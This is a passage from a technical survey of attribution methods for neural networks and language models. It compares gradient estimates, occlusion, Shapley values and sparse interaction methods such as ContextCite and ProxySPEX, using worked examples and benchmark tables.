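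In *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, Valencia and Hendrix (2023) compared such estimates with real mutagenesis on networks that predict whether an RNA sequence codes for a protein. One kind of network learned only to classify. Another also learned to write out the protein, which improved its classification (F1 of 0.96 against 0.91). Valencia and Hendrix tried the plain gradient estimate, integrated gradients with all four bases equally likely as the baseline, and their own variant of integrated gradients. The variant integrates towards a sequence of one repeated base, such as all G, but stops 10% or 25% of the way to stay close to the real sequence.

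The estimates matched mutagenesis acceptably on the weaker classifier, the network that only classified, and poorly on the better one. Even the best method on the better classifier did much worse than the worst method on the weaker one. When they averaged each region's importance over many sequences, their variant's profile on the better classifier correlated with mutagenesis at 0.83 for coding RNA and 0.97 for non-coding RNA, compared with above 0.99 for both on the weaker classifier. Those averages are good enough for finding general patterns, but an analyst can't use them to find which bases mattered in one sequence.

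Their variant took just over a day on one GPU for about 52,000 sequences, and they estimate that mutagenesis would have taken 7 to 22 times as long. They suggest using it as a first pass to choose sequences for closer study, and checking gradient estimates against real mutations before relying on them. They also think it estimates the strongest mutations best. If so, it is better at making a shortlist than you would expect from its overall correlations.

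Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, are more positive about the plain gradient estimate. Across a range of architectures and training settings, they found that it resembles a model's mutagenesis results about as closely as different models' results resemble each other. That is a high standard only if the models agree closely. In the RNA study, networks that differed only in their random starting point had a median correlation of 0.86 if they had learned to write out proteins and 0.53 if they had only learned to classify. A gradient estimate that correlated with the mutagenesis results at only 0.53 could easily get the top five features wrong.

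### Correlations over selected features

A correlation also depends on which features the researchers include. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) tested integrated gradients on edits to a model's internal state. They gave language models stories about ethical disputes, with or without a sentence suggesting the story's author was in the wrong. Then they trained a small module to edit the state at every token, about halfway through the layers, so that the model's predictions under one prompt matched its predictions under the other. They scored each edit with 16 steps of integrated gradients, then switched off selected edits one at a time and measured the actual effect.

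For each response, they compared scores and effects for ten edits: the five with the largest absolute scores and five chosen at random. The median Spearman correlation for integrated gradients was 0.58 on Gemma-4-E4B and 0.68 on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so integrated gradients added information beyond edit size. RelP, the modified gradient that did best at finding planted rules, had correlations of only 0.18 and 0.16.

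Choosing the edits this way makes a high correlation easier to get. If the five top-scoring edits all had positive scores and larger effects than the five random ones, but the order within each group was left to chance, the expected correlation would still be 0.76. Correlations of 0.58 and 0.68 are therefore compatible with a method that separates strong edits from weak ones but can't rank the strong ones. That would be enough for a shortlist, because occlusion then ranks the shortlisted edits.

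When Im and colleagues included every token in ten of the responses, the correlation was lower. They suspect that noise dominates the many small scores. The test on selected edits also gives little evidence about misses, because it includes only five edits from outside the top of each response.

### Estimating every removal from random directions

Correcting each feature's gradient separately takes more computation than occluding each feature. Liaw and colleagues avoid this by estimating the correction for all the features together. They give each feature a weight wᵢ from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted) and implement it by gradually masking attention to the feature. One backward pass gives the gradient term for every feature.

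For the curvature term, let H now be the matrix of second derivatives for all the weights. Its diagonal contains each feature's own curvature, and its other entries contain interactions between features. The method picks a random direction r, with one number per feature, and computes Hr in a few passes. If each number in r is +1 or −1, multiplying rᵢ by entry i of Hr gives feature i's own curvature plus noise from its interactions. The noise averages out over many random directions.

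In terms of these weights, the function with the redundant pair is

f = 2(1 − w_a) + 5(1 − w_b·w_c).

Features b and c interact but have no curvature of their own. If r has the same sign for both, the estimated curvature term for b is −2.5. If the signs differ, it is +2.5. The average is zero, which is correct, because removing b alone changes nothing. (Liaw and colleagues use random complex numbers instead of ±1 so that the method also works for higher-order terms.)

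The full algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient term exactly.
2. For each random direction, compute the curvature and higher-order terms for every feature.
3. Average these estimates for each feature, leaving out the most extreme values.
4. Work out which features have the noisiest estimates and occlude those exactly.

A gradient shortlist uses its exact runs on the features with the largest scores, whereas this algorithm uses them on the features with the least certain estimates. A feature with zero gradient can therefore still get an exact run if it interacts strongly with other features.

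Liaw and colleagues prove that if the model is "stable", the algorithm estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, with high probability, in about

√log(1/ε) / ε

evaluations. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 14 times as many evaluations. The formula leaves out a constant factor, and each evaluation takes longer than an ordinary pass because it computes several orders of derivatives, so it can't tell an analyst how long a 1,000-token prompt would take.

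They also prove that no algorithm that obtains only outputs, gradients and derivatives along chosen directions can improve on this number by more than a constant factor. The proof uses models of the form wᵀAw, where the leave-one-out values are the diagonal entries of the matrix A. Each evaluation gives only the products of A with a couple of vectors, and too few products leave the diagonal uncertain. An algorithm with full access to the model's internal computation might do better.

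Stability means that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. If T⁽ʳ⁾ contains all the coefficients of order r, and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares, the condition is

‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ ≤ α(B) / Bʳ for every order r ≥ 1 and every B > 0.

The guaranteed error is ε·α(4). For the function with the redundant pair, α(4) is at least 57, almost entirely because of the interaction between b and c. Guaranteeing an error below 1, when the whole output is 7, would need an ε of about 0.018. The formula then gives about 114 evaluations, not counting the unknown constant. That could still be relatively few for a long prompt, but one strong interaction is enough to make the guarantee require many more evaluations.

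In their only experiment, Liaw and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages and a question that only the seventh could answer. They ranked the passages by the absolute value of the gradient, and the seventh came first, so a shortlist of one was enough to find the passage that mattered. They measured the exact effect of deleting it, then kept it in the prompt and used the random directions only for the other eleven. With the seventh passage fixed in place, the higher-order terms shrank over the four orders they measured, as stability requires. This doesn't show that the full function is stable. Liaw and colleagues call the experiment "extremely minimal" and acknowledge that occluding all twelve passages might have been faster.

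## Finding features that matter as a group

Even exact leave-one-out scores can all be close to zero when the output plainly depends on the input. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *One Fact, Many Places*, studied this problem in long illustrated documents. One question is about a voter survey and asks for the largest percentage who thought the campaign was dirtier than earlier ones. The answer, 92%, appears in a chart on page 7, a sentence on the same page, and another chart and sentence on page 34, but the benchmark lists only the first chart as evidence. Yuan and colleagues took questions with copies like these that a model had answered correctly. They masked the listed evidence, then every copy they had found:

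| Model | Answers tested | Still correct without the listed evidence | Still correct without any copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of these answers survived the first mask but failed under the second, so more of them depended on the document than the middle column alone would suggest. The samples are small, and some answers survived both masks. GPT-6.1 Sol also kept a third of its answers when the researchers masked the only place that gave the fact, so it probably knew or guessed some of them.

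If two regions give the same figure, masking can't show which one the model used. In either case, masking one region alone leaves the answer unchanged, but masking both changes it.

### Testing pairs

To find out whether features i and j matter together, an analyst removes each one alone and then both:

interaction of i and j = f(x) − f(x without i) − f(x without j) + f(x without both).

This is the sum of the two separate drops minus the joint drop. It is zero if the effects add up, negative if the features are redundant, and positive if they work in combination. On the three-feature example, f = 2a + 5·(1 − (1 − b)(1 − c)), it gives:

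| Pair | Calculation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| b and c | 7 − 7 − 7 + 2 | −5 |
| a and b | 7 − 5 − 7 + 5 | 0 |
| a and c | 7 − 5 − 7 + 5 | 0 |

In the bridge article, sentences A and B have an interaction of −4.6, and the other two pairs have −0.1 each.

A text of n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 4,753 for an article of 98 sentences and 319,600 for a prompt of 800. The 98 sentences also form 152,096 groups of three and about 3 × 10²⁹ groups of all sizes, so testing every group is impossible.

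Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three features. If all three carry the same evidence, removing any two changes nothing, so every pair's interaction is zero. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula. It adds up the outputs from keeping each subset of the group, including none and all of it, with alternating signs, so a group of three takes eight outputs. For three copies of evidence worth 9, the result is +9, the same as for three features that add 9 only when all are present. A negative sign therefore indicates redundancy for pairs but not for triples. The pair tests distinguish these two cases, giving 0 for the copies and +9 for the combination.

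An analyst can run fewer tests by choosing pairs that are likely to matter together. Features with high integrated-gradients scores and occlusion scores near zero are good candidates, and 20 of them make only 190 pairs. In documents, it may be enough to find passages that state the same fact and remove them together. When Yuan and colleagues detected copies automatically, masking them closed 78% of the gap between masking one instance and masking every annotated one. A cruder rule that matched a key string worked at least as well but masked three times the area.

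### Removing or adding one feature at a time

Another way to avoid testing every group is to remove the feature with the largest effect, rescore the rest and repeat. Choosing five of 98 sentences this way takes 480 runs. On the three-feature example, this method removes feature a first because only a has a nonzero score. The scores of b and c are still zero, so it then removes either one, for a total drop of 2. It misses {b, c}, whose removal causes a drop of 5.

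A third removal reveals the mistake, because the output falls from 5 to 0. The analyst can then try restoring each feature on its own. Restoring a raises the output only to 2, while restoring b or c raises it to 5, so the analyst puts a back and leaves b and c removed.

The search can also start from a blank input and add features one at a time. Adding b or c first gives an output of 5, while adding a gives 2, so the search adds either b or c, say b. Adding a next gives 7, while adding c leaves the output at 5. The result is {a, b}, which restores the full output.

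An analyst has to remove every copy of duplicated evidence to destroy it, but only has to keep one copy to preserve it. The smallest sets that keep the output at 7 are {a, b} and {a, c}, so any removal that lowers the output must include at least one feature from each set. Removing a alone does this. Removing both b and c also does, and it lowers the output more.

Removing features one at a time can miss redundant groups, but adding them one at a time can miss groups that work only in combination. For f = 2a + 3bc, addition picks a first and then stops at 2 because neither b nor c alone increases the output, although {b, c} gives 3. Removal works well here. It takes b or c and then a, for a total drop of 5, the largest for any pair.

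### Searching for a small subset of image regions

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, combine both aims in a method called LIMA. It divides an image into 49 regions and builds a ranking by repeatedly adding the region that most improves a score. The score has four parts:

| What it rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| The chosen regions alone keep the image's representation close to the target class | 20 |
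| Removing them moves the representation away from the target class | 5 |
| The model is confident when it receives only the chosen regions | 0.05 |
| The chosen regions differ from one another | 0.01 |

At each step LIMA also places an unpromising region at the bottom of the ranking, so it has fewer candidates to test later. This reduces the maximum number of runs from 2,500 to 1,660. The comparison with integrated gradients used 80 forward and 80 backward passes for the latter, and 5,000 correctly classified ImageNet images per network. These are the areas under the deletion curve (lower is better) and the insertion curve (higher is better) for five of the networks:

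| Network | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: LIMA | Insertion: integrated gradients | Insertion: LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L) | 0.160 | 0.093 | 0.356 | 0.744 |
| ImageBind | 0.141 | 0.128 | 0.558 | 0.746 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.148 | 0.654 |
| ViT-L | 0.153 | 0.099 | 0.240 | 0.741 |
| Swin-L | 0.307 | 0.137 | 0.420 | 0.763 |

In the ImageNet comparison, LIMA won on insertion for all nine networks. It also won on deletion for eight of them, though by less than 0.02 for four of those eight. Integrated gradients won on deletion for the ninth, ResNet-101. LIMA took 6 to 10 times as long.

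The weights help explain why its lead is so much larger on insertion. In the three-feature example, suppose we score a set by four times the output when only that set is present, plus the drop in output when it is removed. The search chooses b first (20, against 10 for a) and then a, because {a, b} scores 30 and {b, c} scores 25. The order b, a, c is the best possible for insertion and the worst for deletion. With equal weights, {b, c} scores 10 and {a, b} scores 9, so the same search finds the most damaging pair to remove. Someone who wants features that matter when removed should give the removal term more weight than Chen and colleagues do.

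The insertion results probably make LIMA look better than it is, for two reasons. First, its score rewards nearly the same thing that the insertion test measures. Second, integrated gradients scores individual pixels, and scattered restored pixels are harder for a network to recognise than whole regions, even if most of the pixels are in the right place.

### How Shapley values divide an interaction

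The Shapley value of a feature is the score that the Shapley–Shubik method gives it, its average contribution over every order of adding the features to a blank input. Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, give an equivalent formula that divides each group's effect equally among its members:

Shapley value of i = Σ (effect of group S) / (number of features in S), over every group S that contains i.

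The Shapley value of b in the three-feature example is 5/1 − 5/2 = 2.5, the same as its integrated-gradients score. Both methods therefore flag b and c, which occlusion scores at zero, but neither shows that b and c belong together. Suppose an output gets 5 if b or c is present, and another 5 if d or e is present. All four features have a Shapley value of 2.5. Removing b and c lowers the output by 5, while removing b and d leaves it unchanged, and the four identical scores don't reveal this difference. The pair test does, giving −5 for b and c and 0 for b and d.

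*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) treats credit for duplicates as an error and proposes a score that credits only information the remaining context can't supply. That score is reasonable for deciding which text to cut from a prompt, but it would hide the groups that this kind of search is meant to find.

Exact Shapley values take 2ⁿ runs, or about a million for 20 features. A common shortcut is to sample random orders of the features. Each order takes about n runs, so 100 orders of 98 sentences take about 9,800 runs. In the three-feature example, 100 orders would estimate b's value with a standard error of 0.25.

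Kernel SHAP fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs for random subsets of the input features. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Kernel SHAP with 1,000 runs did worse than integrated gradients on deletion for all nine networks, but better on insertion for eight of them. The results don't distinguish weaknesses of Shapley values from errors in estimating those values.

### A linear model of random removals

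ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needs far fewer runs because it assumes that only a few sentences matter and that their effects roughly add up. It works like this:

1. Remove a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with probability one half.
2. Record the probability of the original reply and convert it to log-odds.
3. Repeat for 32 to 256 subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which sentences are present, using LASSO, a form of regression that sets small weights to zero.

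The weights are the attribution scores. For the article with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, with two language models. They removed the top one, three or five sentences and measured the drop in log-probability. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat occlusion and the gradient norm. When one sentence is removed, it can at best tie with occlusion, but the results for three and five show that exact single removals don't always give the best short list. Redundancy may be part of the reason, because random removals often take out one copy of the evidence and so reveal the effect of the other.

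Without the LASSO penalty and with enough runs, this method gives 2, 2.5 and 2.5 on the three-feature example. The linear model correctly predicts that removing b and c together lowers the output by 5, but wrongly predicts that removing b alone lowers it by 2.5. Its R², the share of the variation across random removals that it explains, is 0.73. Adding one term for b and c together would raise this to 1.

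ContextCite is good at finding a single strong influence. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context, it ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. It did much worse in *Cited but Unused* (2026), which tested whether attribution scores can identify claims that really came from the model's sources. With 64 runs per claim on Qwen2.5-7B, ContextCite had an AUROC of 0.507, no better than guessing, and leave-one-out had 0.541. According to the paper, a model can often produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from memory, so removing a source has little effect even when the claim came from it.

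### Recovering the interactions themselves

A linear model has one weight per feature. An analyst can also describe groups by writing the output as a sum of separate effects and interactions, such as 2a + 5b + 5c − 5bc. With n features there are 2ⁿ possible terms, and finding them all takes 2ⁿ runs. Kang and colleagues showed that far fewer runs are enough if nearly all the terms are zero.

One method runs the model on chosen subsets of the features and combines the outputs into totals, each the sum of a known collection of terms. When most terms are zero, many totals contain just one nonzero term, which a few extra runs can identify. Subtracting that term from the other totals that include it leaves more totals with just one nonzero term, so the process can continue until it has found all the nonzero terms.

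Finding a group of features can explain cases that scores for individual features describe badly. In "Her acting never fails to impress", a sentiment classifier treats "never" and "fails" as negative separately but strongly positive together. Removing "never" changes the sentence's score from +0.98 to −0.96.

Some evidence supports the assumption that few terms are nonzero. On three models with about 20 features, Kang and colleagues needed only a few thousand of the roughly one million terms for an R² near 1. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) also found that the vast majority of interactions in language models were close to zero. But a few thousand terms, though a small fraction of a million, are still too many to read as a short list. The theory also assumes that the nonzero groups are scattered at random, whereas words that interact in pairs tend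 to appear together in larger groups too.

Small errors in the outputs can also become large errors in this decomposition. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a Fourier transform, whose terms depend on whether the number of removed features in a group is odd or even. It handles about 1,000 features and predicts the effects of random removals about 20% better than methods that score features separately. In one question with 128 sentences of context, its top three-way interaction was the three sentences that people had marked as necessary. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that such human labels are a flat list, so a match confirms that SPEX found the right sentences but not that they interact in the way it describes.

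*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. It assumes that important large groups usually contain important smaller ones. In a test on 40 inputs, more than 80% of the immediate subgroups of important groups were important too. Decision trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the outputs and extracts the interactions from it. About 200 terms are enough to preserve its accuracy.

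| Method | What it assumes | Runs of the model |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | Few features matter and their effects add up | 32 to 256 |
| Sparse transform of Kang and colleagues | K nonzero groups, each with at most t features | Proportional to K·t·log n |
| SPEX | Few large interactions, mostly among fewer than five features | About 20,000 for 100 features |
| ProxySPEX | The same, and large groups contain important smaller ones | About 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features |

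For 100 features, testing all 4,950 pairs takes about as many model runs as the largest ProxySPEX budget. ProxySPEX can also find groups larger than pairs. Its advantage grows with input length because, for n features, its budget grows as n·log n while the number of pairs grows as n².

ProxySPEX can also search directly for the set of a given size whose removal changes the output most. Running the language model on every set is impossible, but predicting the output from 200 terms is quick, so Butler and colleagues use integer programming to find the set with the largest predicted change. Removing that set changed the real output over 20% more than removing the features a linear model ranked highest. With the exact terms for the three-feature example, this search would find {b, c}. On a real model the prediction may be wrong, so the analyst should remove the chosen set and measure the drop,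 which takes one more run.

A successor, ProxySHAP, had lower error than ProxySPEX on 54 datasets. It also fits trees, then uses the same runs to estimate and correct the trees' errors. The correction becomes unreliable for larger groups, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features. For inputs with more features, the number of runs should be much larger than nᵏ⁻¹, where n is the number of features and k is the largest group size. For triples among 98 sentences, that means far more than 9,604 runs.

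### When there are many copies

ContextCite and ProxySPEX both remove each feature with probability one half, which makes heavily repeated evidence hard to find. If a fact has m copies, only one run in 2ᵐ removes them all, which is one in four for two copies but one in 1,024 for ten. In the remaining runs at least one copy is left, so the fact appears not to matter.

An analyst can remove all copies of a fact together much more often by first drawing the number of features to remove at random, from none to all, and then choosing which ones at random. All m copies are then missing in an average of one run out of m + 1, or one in 11 for ten copies. With 64 runs and five copies, the analyst would expect about 11 runs without the fact, compared with two if each feature were removed independently with probability one half. However, more of the inputs are nearly empty, and the model's behaviour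 on those may be a poor guide to the original prediction.
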